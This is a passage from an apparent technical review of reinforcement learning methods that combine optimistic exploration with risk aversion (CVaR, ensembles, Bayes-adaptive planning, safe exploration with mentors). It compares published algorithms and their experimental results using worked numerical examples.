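$$\mu_E=\mu_\phi+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[m\,\frac{\partial\bar z(s,a)}{\partial a}\Big|_{a=\mu_\phi}\Big],\qquad m=\log\frac PC+1$$

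The small step keeps the collected data relevant to the target policy. The score also does not include the mean return, so without this limit, an agent maximising the score could keep choosing unfamiliar but worthless actions.

Noise has a weaker effect on this step than on the score. In the derivation, z̄ changes with the action but the pessimistic distribution stays fixed, which drops the term that would steer the agent away from noise. With z̄ at its mean, the step points toward a higher μ + βσₑ, as it would for an ordinary optimistic agent. Noise affects only the step's length, through m. Since P lies between 0.5 and 1, m lies between 1 and 1.69, so noise shortens the step by at most about 41%. Liu and colleagues also mention automatic differentiation of the whole objective, which would restore the missing term, so their code may avoid noise more strongly than the formula implies.

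The target policy is trained to maximize expected return, as in DSAC. Liu and colleagues label their method risk-averse in a comparison table, but their appendix makes clear that the method aims for the highest expected return rather than a safe policy.

### Results on tasks with added noise

The first test, GridChaos, is a square in which the agent moves toward a goal in the top right corner. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Random noise shifts its movements by different amounts in each quarter of the square. In the standard version, where the left half is noisier, OVD-Explorer averaged 59 points over five runs, DSAC scored 0, and DOAC, a distributional version of an optimistic actor-critic that ignores noise, scored 3. In one trial, DSAC and DOAC got stuck in the left half.

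Across all ten noise settings, OVD-Explorer averaged 42, compared with 22 for DOAC and 10 for DSAC. Each run scores either about 100 or nothing, so these averages mean roughly 21, 11 and 5 successes in 50 runs. OVD-Explorer's lead was largest when the noise was strong and away from the goal. In four settings with more noise near the goal, it averaged 30 and DOAC averaged 20. This difference is about two runs in 20, so it shows little except that avoiding noise did not keep the agent from reaching the goal.

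The second test adds random disturbances to five MuJoCo tasks. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Noisy task | DSAC | DOAC | OVD-Explorer, normal version | OVD-Explorer, quantile version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 465 ± 54 | 345 ± 20 | 524 ± 11 | 514 ± 18 |
| HalfCheetah | 432 ± 39 | 402 ± 37 | 447 ± 39 | 454 ± 56 |
| Hopper | 239 ± 20 | 253 ± 13 | 235 ± 15 | 239 ± 10 |
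| Pusher | −27.3 ± 3.8 | −29.8 ± 4.3 | −25.7 ± 3.6 | −26.1 ± 3.6 |
| Double pendulum | 932.8 ± 1.9 | 382 ± 139 | 932.7 ± 2.3 | 933.5 ± 2.7 |

Ignoring noise clearly hurt DOAC on Ant and the double pendulum. But OVD-Explorer clearly beat DSAC, which does not explore optimistically, only on Ant. The quantile version of OVD-Explorer scored about 4% higher than DSAC on average on the tasks with added noise, and 15% higher on five standard tasks without it. This pattern suggests that optimism helped more than noise avoidance, although the two sets differ by one task and high-scoring tasks dominate both averages.

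Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the noisy Ant episodes. The better version of OVD-Explorer significantly outperformed DSAC at 100, 250 and 500 steps, but not at 750 (p = 0.15) or 1,000 (p = 0.10). For the longer episodes, they reduced the step size from 0.05 to as little as 0.001, which brings the behaviour policy close to DSAC's. They report only average returns for all these tasks, so whether the method improves the lower tail of returns is unknown.

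### The dispute over adding the two uncertainties

A more direct way to combine the two attitudes is to add a term for each:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mu(a)+c_e\,\sigma_e(a)-c_a\,\sigma_a(a)$$

The weights cₑ and cₐ set the strength of the optimism and of the caution. In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024) object to adding the two kinds of uncertainty together. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training while noise does not, so they argue that a weighted sum underestimates the combined effect of epistemic uncertainty and leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable learning.

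Their alternative starts with a return distribution made of five normal distributions. The agent is unsure of the parameters, so it keeps a belief about them in the form of ten weighted points per component. It summarises the belief by its first ten moments (the averages of the parameters, their squares and so on) and feeds these into the model of the return. A single distribution Z then reflects both noise and ignorance, and the agent picks the action with the highest

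$$\mathbb{E}[Z]-\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

This rule is itself additive. If the variance covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, as intended, then by the law of total variance it is the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part. The rule subtracts both parts, so it doesn't reward the agent for trying unfamiliar actions.

The difference is visible in the earlier choice between a safe action, which returns 5, and a risky one, which returns 0 with probability p and 10 otherwise. If the agent considers every p from 0.05 to 0.25 equally likely, the risky action has a mean return of 8.5, a σₑ of 0.58 and a σₐ of 3.52.

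| Rule | Before learning | After learning p = 0.2 | After learning p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, cₑ = cₐ = 1 | 5.55: tries it | 4: leaves it | 7.3: keeps it |
| Additive, cₑ = 1, cₐ = 0.5 | 7.3: tries it | 6: keeps it | 8.4: keeps it |
| Mean minus total variance | −4.25: avoids it | −8: avoids it | 4.75: avoids it |

In the last row, the score at p = 0.2 is the mean of 8 minus the variance of 16. The additive rule does what the combined rule requires when the weights are equal. With a smaller cₐ, it takes too much risk because of the weight rather than the addition. An agent that subtracts the total variance never tries the risky action, even if it knows that p is 0.05. Its choice also depends on the unit of reward. If all rewards are divided by ten, the risky action scores 0.72 before learning and 0.64 at p = 0.2. Both scores are above the safe action's 0.5, so the agent always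 takes the risky action.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested their agent on two Atari games with sparse rewards and a highway driving simulator, with ten runs each. In the published learning curves, it collected more reward than three agents that act on epistemic uncertainty, on noise, or on an additive combination of the two. But the agents also differ in how they represent and learn returns, so the curves cannot show that the action rule caused the improvement. A fair test would use the same critics for every agent and change only the action rule.

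Addition has a weakness if σₑ measures disagreement about the mean, because the agent then has no incentive to explore an action when its critics disagree only about the lower tail.

### One risk estimate per critic

An ensemble avoids this problem if it computes each critic's CVaR before combining the critics. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) does this with four C51 critics, each trained on about a third of the data. It then applies a second risk measure, such as CVaR, across the four results. The paper calls this composite risk and proves that if both measures are coherent, meaning that they satisfy a standard set of consistency conditions, the composite is too.

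For the two critics (0, 10, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 10, 10), the CVaRs at α = 0.5 are 5 and 0. SENTINEL takes the worse half of these, which gives a composite score of 0, while their average is 2.5. An optimistic agent would take the better half and get 5. SENTINEL uses the same order as the combined rule, first accounting for noise within each critic and then for ignorance across critics, but it is pessimistic about both.

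Eriksson and colleagues also prove that their additive formulation equals the plain average of the critics' CVaRs. This average neither penalises nor rewards ignorance, so an action's value under it is always at least as high as under the composite formulation. The result supports the claim that additive rules are less cautious, but only in the sense that they lack a penalty on ignorance, which would work against optimistic exploration.

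Their main test was a five-lane highway with ten other vehicles and a discrete set of actions. The table shows means over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, with standard errors for the number of crashes.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| SENTINEL, average of CVaRs | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL, composite | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |
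| UA-DQN (Clements and colleagues) | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 ± 14 |

Caution about both noise and ignorance nearly halved crashes, while caution about noise alone did not reduce them. This is useful evidence for pessimism in a task where mistakes during learning are harmful. We can conclude little from it about optimistic additive rules, because no SENTINEL variant had a bonus for ignorance. UA-DQN explores uncertain actions, but it also uses different critics, so either or both could explain its higher crash count.

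*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) also combines an ensemble with distributional critics, for driving through intersections where the view is partly blocked. The agent uses its noise estimate to balance risk against travel time. After training, it uses epistemic uncertainty for caution rather than exploration, recognising situations it has not been trained for so that it can avoid unfounded decisions.

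### Optimism without a risk-averse goal

Two other methods have names or settings that suggest risk aversion but adjust only the agent's attitude to errors in its value estimates. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (Moskovitz et al., 2021) shifts the estimated return up or down according to how much two distributional critics disagree. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm chooses how optimistic to be, favouring settings that have improved the return. The method is designed to raise the average return in continuous control tasks. Pessimism helps because actor-critic methods tend to overestimate values, not because the returns are noisy.

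QU-SAC, the policy-learning algorithm of Luis and colleagues, trains its actor on the mean return plus λ times the epistemic standard deviation. A positive λ encourages exploration, and a negative one makes the agent cautious when learning from a fixed dataset. Luis and colleagues call the negative setting risk-averse, but the penalty disappears once the agent knows the environment. If p is known to be 0.2, both methods would choose the risky action, with a mean return of 8, over the safe action, which returns 5.

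### A power network in 2026

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) has the same gap between what it estimates and what it optimises. It trains a controller that sets generators, batteries and voltage equipment in local electricity networks. An ensemble of distributional critics, each run several times with random parts of the critic switched off, produces many return distributions for every action. The epistemic estimate is the average squared Wasserstein distance of these distributions from a central one, which is the same quantity as the quantile-by-quantile variance of Clements and colleagues.

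Because the action space is large, the controller generates a limited set of candidate actions near the actor's output. During training, it picks the candidate with the highest sum of mean return and a bonus, which is a multiple of the epistemic estimate. It adjusts the multiple to keep the bonus at a chosen fraction of the return, and lowers this fraction over time. The actor maximises the mean return minus a penalty for breaking network limits. The aleatoric estimate affects neither step, so the controller is optimistic but not averse to noise.

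The aleatoric estimate is the average variance within the critics, which Clements and colleagues showed to be too high. For the two critics described earlier, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates would add up to 28.1, which exceeds the total variance of 23.4 because both estimates count disagreement about the shape of the distribution. Zhang also rewards the critics for disagreeing on data they have already seen. This keeps the ensemble from collapsing, but it could sustain the bonus in familiar states.

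The larger test had 907 connection points and 286 action dimensions. In the learning curves, Zhang's controller reached a higher final reward and a lower constraint cost than six other learning methods. It also visited more distinct operating conditions than a version that explored with random noise, and a larger share of those conditions respected the network's limits. This is direct evidence that the epistemic bonus improved exploration. After training, a conservative optimiser takes over when epistemic uncertainty is high. At one threshold, it took over in 76% of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess constraint cost in critical states.

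Özalp's *Stochastic Actor-Critic* penalises noise only to counter overestimation. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies risk aversion to costs rather than to the return.

### A continuous-control agent trained on CVaR

UA-DDPG, an older method, combines seeking the unknown with avoiding noise more completely. In *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) train several actors with several distributional critics. The agent averages the critics' quantiles, and each actor maximises a weighted sum of these averages, with weights that can give the mean or CVaR.

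To explore, the agent starts from the best actor's action and finds the direction in which the critics' disagreement grows fastest. It checks several points along that line and takes the one with the most disagreement. At first it does this at every step, then less often, down to a fixed minimum such as 10% of steps. The agent chooses these actions without using the estimated return, so they are not optimistic in the strict sense. It may try an action because its value is uncertain, even when its best plausible value is poor. The disagreement is also measured across all quantiles, including the high ones that a CVaR actor's objective excludes.

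Kanazawa and colleagues tested the risk-averse objective only on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 20 runs per agent:

| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| DDPG, the method UA-DDPG extends | 1,111 ± 296 |
| DDPG with one distributional critic | 1,266 ± 149 |
| UA-DDPG, trained on the mean | 1,675 ± 242 |
| UA-DDPG, trained on the lowest third of quantiles | 1,742 ± 191 |

Most of the improvement came from the ensemble and its exploration. The risk-averse objective added 67 points, about one standard error of the difference, so that gain could be due to chance. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that avoiding risky actions may keep the robot from falling. But they describe Hopper as deterministic, which makes it a poor test of whether the objective avoids noise, and they did not report the CVaR of the returns.

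They also tested a risk-neutral version of UA-DDPG on a simulated power grid with randomly changing loads, using ten runs. After 4,800 steps it was well ahead, at −48 compared with −123 for DDPG. By 15,000 steps DDPG had improved to −27, while UA-DDPG was still at −46. Kanazawa and colleagues note that exploring by epistemic uncertainty may be harder in a random environment than in a deterministic one. They did not test the CVaR version on the grid, where the random loads would have created risk for it to avoid.

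## Limiting harm while the agent is still learning

The tests in the previous section could ignore the damage an agent does while it learns, because a simulated robot that falls over just starts the next episode. A real robot or a patient can't start again so easily, and optimistic exploration leads the agent to try the actions whose results it can predict least well.

A CVaR objective limits only the risk in the final policy's returns. It does not limit the risk of low returns during training, or the risk of high total regret, which varies between training runs. Suppose the risky action returns 0 with probability p = 0.2, and the agent shifts its return distribution with c = 0.4. The agent tries the risky action about 29 times before it settles on the safe one, and about six of those trials return 0. (With a 95% confidence band, it tries the risky action about 328 times, and about 66 of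 those trials return 0.) The final policy has no risk, since the safe action always returns 5. Total regret is about 87 in a typical run, but misleading early returns can keep an agent on the wrong action for much longer.

### When there is no second attempt

Optimistic exploration relies on the agent learning from its wrong guesses, which it cannot do if a bad outcome ends the process. Suppose a return of 0 means a wrecked robot. With p at 0.2, the agent has about a 1 in 650 chance of completing its 29 trials. Even with p at 0.05, where the risky action has the higher CVaR, it completes them only 23% of the time. If it kept taking the risky action, it would collect a total of 190 on average before the wreck. The safe action would match that total after 38 episodes and then exceed it. The CVaR of a single episode leaves out the later returns lost to a wreck because it counts the wreck only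 as a return of 0.

Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism assumes later gains can offset early mistakes. In their model, the agent sees an input x in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount. For example, the reward for committing could be 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from familiar ones and L is a constant. If the average distance is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms therefore take too much risk just by trying every action once at the start.

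Most regret guarantees exclude such cases by assuming that rewards are bounded and that the agent either restarts after each episode or can get from any state to any other. The earlier bounds for static CVaR also rely on restarts and on returns between 0 and 1. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why some assumption is necessary with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance, so optimistic and pessimistic agents both have to guess.

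*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in a very broad class of environments. Because such an agent has to keep trying everything, every conceivable event, including the agent's destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever.

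### Caution toward both uncertainties

The main alternative to the combined rule is to be averse to ignorance as well as noise. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) start from a prior over possible environments and add the history of observations to the state, so that a policy can take account of what the agent will learn. In the resulting Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent maximises the CVaR of its total return G, which depends both on which environment the agent is in and on the noise within that environment.

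Rigter and colleagues prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary with a limited budget:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G_\pi)=\min_{\delta,\xi}\mathbb{E}_{\delta,\xi}[G_\pi],\qquad 0\le\delta(T)\prod_{t}\xi_T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le\frac1\alpha$$

T is a possible transition function, δ(T) is the factor by which the adversary changes the prior probability of T, and ξ_T contains the factors by which it changes the transition probabilities under T. The limit applies to every T and every sequence of states and actions. Within this single limit, the adversary can make bad environments more likely, bad luck within an environment more likely, or both.

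Suppose the agent has one chance to act, p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and α is 0.25. The overall chance of a zero is 0.15. The adversary can raise this to 0.6, which lowers the value of the risky action to 4. One way is to raise the probability that p is 0.25 from 50% to 67.5%, and to raise the chance of a zero from 25% to 74% if p is 0.25 and from 5% to 31% if p is 0.05. For each value of p, the factors by which its probability and the chance of a zero change multiply to 4, which is 1/α (1.35 × 2.96 for 0.25 and 0.65 × 6.15 for 0.05). Since 4 is less than 5, this agent declines the risky action. An optimist assumes that p is 0.05, values the action at 8 and accepts it.

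For tasks with several steps, Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game between the agent and an adversary. An extra state variable y, which starts at α, tracks the adversary's budget. After each action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ of at most 1/y, keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. Once the next state occurs, y is multiplied by that state's factor. When y reaches 1, the adversary can't make further changes.

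The algorithm, RA-BAMCP, approximates the solution with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search alternates between the agent's moves, the adversary's moves and chance. Because the adversary has infinitely many moves, the search starts with a few and gradually adds others chosen by Bayesian optimisation.

One test was a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The average probability of winning a round is 10/11, but the agent doesn't know the true probability, which changes between games. The table shows the money left at the end of 2,000 games.

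| Agent | CVaR at α = 0.03 | CVaR at α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 0 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| CVaR planner using average odds, α = 0.03 | 0 | 10.45 | 15.72 |
| CVaR planner using average odds, α = 0.2 | 0 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Bayes-adaptive planner for the mean | 0 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

At α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP hardly bets. The planner that uses average odds does bet, and it loses everything in the worst 3% of games. It treats rounds as independent, so it calculates the chance of six losses in a row as about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, a first loss raises the chance of a second from 9% to 55%, and six losses in a row occur in nearly 2% of games. At α = 0.2, the two CVaR planners perform about equally well.

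In a second test, the agent chose a car's route along roads with unknown travel times. RA-BAMCP clearly had the best CVaR at α = 0.2, with 27.8 against 24.7 for the next best method. At α = 0.03, a policy-gradient method had a slightly better CVaR than RA-BAMCP.

Rigter (2022) reports in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the algorithm was difficult to scale beyond these small problems. If the search fails to find the adversary's best moves, the agent underestimates its risk. The method also needs an informative prior, because the tail of an arbitrary prior is not a meaningful measure of danger.

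### Why a cautious agent may still explore

The agent that declines the risky action in a single round may take it if more rounds follow. Suppose CVaR applies to the total over two rounds. Taking the safe action twice gives 10. The agent can instead start with the risky action, then switch to the safe one if it gets 10 or try the risky one again if it gets 0. The total is then 0 with probability 0.0325, 10 with probability 0.1175 and 15 otherwise, and its CVaR is 10.7.

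After a zero, the probability that p is 0.25 rises from 50% to 83%, yet the agent repeats the risky action because a win would make up for the loss, not to learn more about p. Over ten rounds, always taking the risky action has a CVaR of about 64, against 50 for the safe action, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Letting wins offset losses may suit an investor with a single account, but it doesn't suit a doctor treating one patient per round, since good results for some patients don't compensate the others. The combined rule applies CVaR to each episode separately, so gains in one episode can't offset losses in another.

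A cautious agent may also explore for information. Suppose there are 100 rounds and p is either 0.05 or 0.6. When p = 0.6, the risky action returns 4 on average, less than the safe action. If both values are equally likely, the adversary can put all the probability on 0.6, since this only doubles that value's probability and the budget allows a factor of 1/α = 4. No policy can then average more than the 500 that the safe action guarantees, so exploring can't help. But if the prior probability that p = 0.6 is only 10%, the adversary can raise it to at most 40%. The agent can then try the risky action ten times, keep using it if it returns at most three zeros, and reach a CVaR of about 740. More generally, exploration can raise the CVaR above what the safe action guarantees only if the environments in which exploration loses have a total prior probability below α.

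### Caution toward ignorance alone

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in nearly deterministic applications such as driving, most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. They average over the noise in each possible environment first, then apply a risk measure to the resulting means. One version uses exponential utility:

$$U_\beta(\pi)=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim b}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[R]\big)\big]$$

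Here μ is an environment drawn from the agent's beliefs b, R is the return, and a negative β makes the agent averse to ignorance. Another version takes the CVaR, over those beliefs, of the mean return in each environment. In both versions, the aversion fades as the agent becomes certain about the environment. The table compares the CVaR version with the two earlier rules for a single round at α = 0.25, where the safe action is worth 5.

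| Rule | p equally likely 0.05 or 0.25 | Known p = 0.25 | Known p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about p, averse to noise | 8: risky | 0: safe | 8: risky |
| Averse to both | 4: safe | 0: safe | 8: risky |
| Averse to ignorance only | 7.5: risky | 7.5: risky | 9.5: risky |

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested the exponential version on a gridworld, with about 100 runs per setting. The risk-averse agent behaved almost like a risk-neutral one and had only slightly fewer falls, while risk-seeking agents explored too much and had more regret. In an option-pricing task, an agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, but agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. A more negative β should produce more caution, so this experiment gives little evidence on whether β controls caution as intended.

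An agent this cautious can still learn. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty for ignorance shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of data points. The agent samples from its posterior, and for bandits with linear rewards its ordinary regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### A cautious car that learned to drive faster

Caution during training can also improve the final result on a real vehicle. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. Their agent pools the return distributions of an ensemble of critics and maximises the CVaR of the pool. It also starts with a low speed limit and raises the limit only while the critics' CVaR remains favourable.

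Pooling the critics' return distributions sometimes penalises disagreement by giving a CVaR below the average of the critics' own CVaRs. If two critics estimate p as 0.05 and 0.45, their CVaRs at α = 0.25 are 8 and 0, which average 4, but the pooled distribution has a CVaR of 0. If the estimates are 0.05 and 0.25, the average and the pooled CVaR are both 4, so there is no extra penalty. To increase caution further, Stachowicz and Levine train the critics to predict a wide spread of returns for actions beyond the current limits.

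On the real car, the agent failed twice during training, while soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises mean return, failed four times. The agent also reached 3.32 metres per second, compared with 2.92 for SAC. The failure counts are too small to show much, but simulations on two terrains support them. The table shows failures over 250,000 training steps and final speeds in metres per second, averaged over five runs.

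| Agent | Failures, flat | Speed, flat | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a constraint on failures | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Both components reduced failures, and neither reduced speed much. This is good evidence that learning doesn't always require optimism, but the result depends on a special feature of driving. The agent learns something about fast driving by driving slowly, so it can approach the dangerous actions gradually. In the safe and risky example, the safe action reveals nothing about p, so a cautious agent never learns it.

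### The tail of regret

A whole training run can go badly even if each individual mistake is tolerable. For example, an agent with too small an optimistic shift can permanently abandon the better action after one or two unlucky trials. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Fan and Glynn that some bandit algorithms designed to minimize expected regret have extremely heavy tails of high-regret runs like this.

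Khodadadian and Moharrami analyse optimistic algorithms with larger bonuses than usual. One of their bonuses is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\,S\ln2+\mu K^{q}}{n}}$$

where S is the number of states, K the number of episodes, n the number of visits, and μ and q are settings. Standard bonuses grow with the logarithm of K instead of a power. Above a baseline level, their bound on the probability of large regret first falls like the tail of a normal distribution, then levels off. The remaining probability covers runs in which the agent's estimates are so far off that its values are no longer optimistic.

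With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and μ = 1, the bound on this remaining probability is about 0.8% for q = 0.25 and practically zero for q = 0.5. But raising q from 0.25 to 0.5 also multiplies the K-dependent part of the expected-regret bound by ten. A designer who wants fewer disastrous runs may therefore have to accept more exploration, and more of the losses it causes, in ordinary runs.

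Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, study the average regret over the worst α share of cases, where both the environment and the learning process are random. For the least favourable prior, the lowest achievable value of this average is at most of order H√(SAK) log(1/α), ignoring smaller terms and other logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of episodes and H the number of steps in each. Their lower bound, for three states and α below a quarter, is of order H√(AK log(1/α)). Going from the worst 5% of cases to the worst 0.1% raises the leading term of the upper bound by a factor of at most 2.3, but the same change in a static CVaR objective raises the leading term of the unavoidable regret by a factor of about 7.

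The constants in the upper bound are too large for practical use. With the same 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound at the worst 5% falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 40 billion episodes.

Both papers concern learners that maximise the expected return, so a learner with low regret can still do a lot of harm. For example, when p is 0.2, such a learner can take the risky action in every episode and have no regret, even though one episode in five returns 0.

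### Simulators, constraints and reversible actions

A natural precaution is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. Keramati and colleagues tested their diabetes agent this way. However, Rigter notes that a perfectly accurate simulator is often impossible to build, and Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will meet new situations after deployment. Simulated data also make the agent more certain about the simulator, which may not match the world. If p is 0.1 in the simulator but 0.2 in the world, the agent becomes very confident that the risky action has a CVaR of 6, when its true CVaR is 2.

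A constraint can also limit exploration. Liaw and Plaut describe methods that require a known safe fallback, a limit on how bad one step can be, and a known margin by which the fallback satisfies the constraint. Suppose the average return must be at least 4, the safe action returns 5, and no action returns less than 0. The agent can then explore in up to a fifth of episodes. But if it still needs 29 trials, the constraint only spreads the six zero returns over about 145 episodes.

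Constraints protect less well when the agent has to learn them, because it learns what violates them partly through its own violations. In Stachowicz and Levine's driving simulations, adding a constraint on failures to SAC reduced failures by only 5% on flat ground and 13% on bumpy ground. In a running task, the constraint roughly halved failures, from 152 to 80.

A designer can also restrict optimism to actions the agent can recover from. Liaw and Plaut assume that similar inputs give similar rewards and that committing is beneficial at the most familiar input. Committing at distance d from that input therefore loses less than Ld in a single round, where L is the maximum rate at which reward changes with distance. Their algorithm explores only within a trusted region and stops committing wherever the data show harm. Its average regret goes to zero for inputs from any fixed distribution,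 although the bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, the agent can't explore safely, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

When no safe action is available, the agent can ask a human mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks when a situation is unlike those it has seen. They prove that it can approach its mentor's performance in environments with irreversible mistakes while asking less and less often. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. Both guarantees are mathematical and depend on a mentor who avoids catastrophe.

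Even if the average chance of catastrophe per step is low, a catastrophe can be almost certain over many steps. If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1), the average over 1,000 steps is only about 0.65%, but the agent has a 99.9% chance of a catastrophe by then. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes between the average and the total chance, and guarantees that the total chance goes to zero.

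### Can faster learning reduce harm?

Defenders of optimism can reply that an agent that learns slowly also does harm, and for longer. In the diabetes simulations, the optimistic agent had fewer severe blood-glucose episodes during training than one that explored at random. The same can happen in the choice between the safe and the risky action. An agent that acts at random in 10% of episodes takes the risky action in at least 5% of them, even if it prefers the safe one from the start. If p is 0.2, it gets as many zeros as the optimistic agent, six, after about 600 episodes, and it keeps getting more. The optimistic agent does more harm in the first few dozen episodes but less over thousands.

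The driving simulations also give this reply some support. PPO, which needs much more data than SAC, had 2,750 failures on flat ground, almost ten times as many as SAC, and still drove at less than half SAC's speed. But the two algorithms differ in many ways, and neither explores optimistically. RACER had only a quarter of SAC's failures because it was more cautious, so learning faster is not the only way to reduce harm.

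## Testing whether optimism and risk aversion interfere

Optimism and risk aversion may each work well alone but interfere with each other when combined. A risk-averse agent may ignore the good outcomes its exploration finds, and an optimistic agent may end up with a policy that takes more risk than its objective allows. An experimenter has to vary both optimism and risk aversion in the same agent to detect either problem.

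Keramati and colleagues varied how their agents explored but trained them all on CVaR, so their results can't show whether optimism helps a risk-averse agent as much as a risk-neutral one. Mavrin and colleagues switched to a risk-averse decision rule in their driving test only after training on the mean, so that rule could not have interfered with exploration.

### Three of the four combinations

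*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to testing this. It compares a risk-neutral agent, a risk-averse agent and an optimistic risk-averse agent, leaving out only the optimistic risk-neutral agent. All three maximise average reward subject to a limit on costs. The risk-neutral agent, SAC-Lagrangian, limits the average cost, while the risk-averse agent, WCSAC, limits the CVaR of the cost.

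The third agent, ORAC, adds optimism to WCSAC. It lowers each estimated cost quantile by a multiple of the cost critics' disagreement and computes the CVaR of the result. It also raises the estimated reward in proportion to the disagreement between two reward critics. At each step it shifts the policy's action in the direction that improves both estimates, giving more weight to cost when the optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit.

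The main test is a maze with two routes to a goal. On the short route, a guard is present in 10% or 15% of episodes. Passing costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, while the long route always costs 4. The limit is 5 and α is 0.05. The short route's average cost is at most 4.7, but its worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long one. Each agent had ten runs per setting:

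| Agent | Runs that learned the long route, 15% guard | Average steps | Runs that learned the long route, 10% guard | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| WCSAC | 6 | 308,000 | 3 | 425,000 |
| ORAC | 10 | 230,000 | 8 | 263,000 |

Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The step counts treat each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC averaged 180,000 steps in the 15% setting, fewer than ORAC. Optimism therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from getting stuck.

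The missing agent would have added little in this maze. SAC-Lagrangian took the short route in all 20 runs, which is the right choice for its own objective, so optimism could not have improved its choice of route. A fair test needs a problem that is hard to explore under both objectives.

The gains were smaller in two robot navigation tasks and a building-energy simulator. In the simulator, ORAC's average reward was −1,299 compared with −1,418 for WCSAC, and its CVaR cost was 703 compared with 700, both below the limit of 720. One navigation task also shows why an experiment needs several bonus sizes. With a cost limit of 10 and α at 0.5, the CVaR cost was 11.9 without optimism, and 14.3, 9.6 and 10.3 with multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the cost critics' disagreement. The margins on these figures are 3 to 7 points, so the differences may be due to chance, but a test with only one multiplier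 could have made optimism look harmful or helpful.

### A two-by-two experiment

A complete test needs four agents, one for each combination of optimism (on or off) and objective (mean or CVaR). They should use the same critics, network size, training budget and random seeds. The agents without optimism still need some way to explore, so all four should take random actions at the same low rate. The experimenter should tune the optimism bonus separately for each objective, on problems outside the test, because a bonus that works well for the mean may be too small for CVaR. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) describes a planner that would suit this test because it penalizes plans for aleatoric uncertainty and has a separate bonus for epistemic uncertainty, so an experimenter could turn off either one alone.

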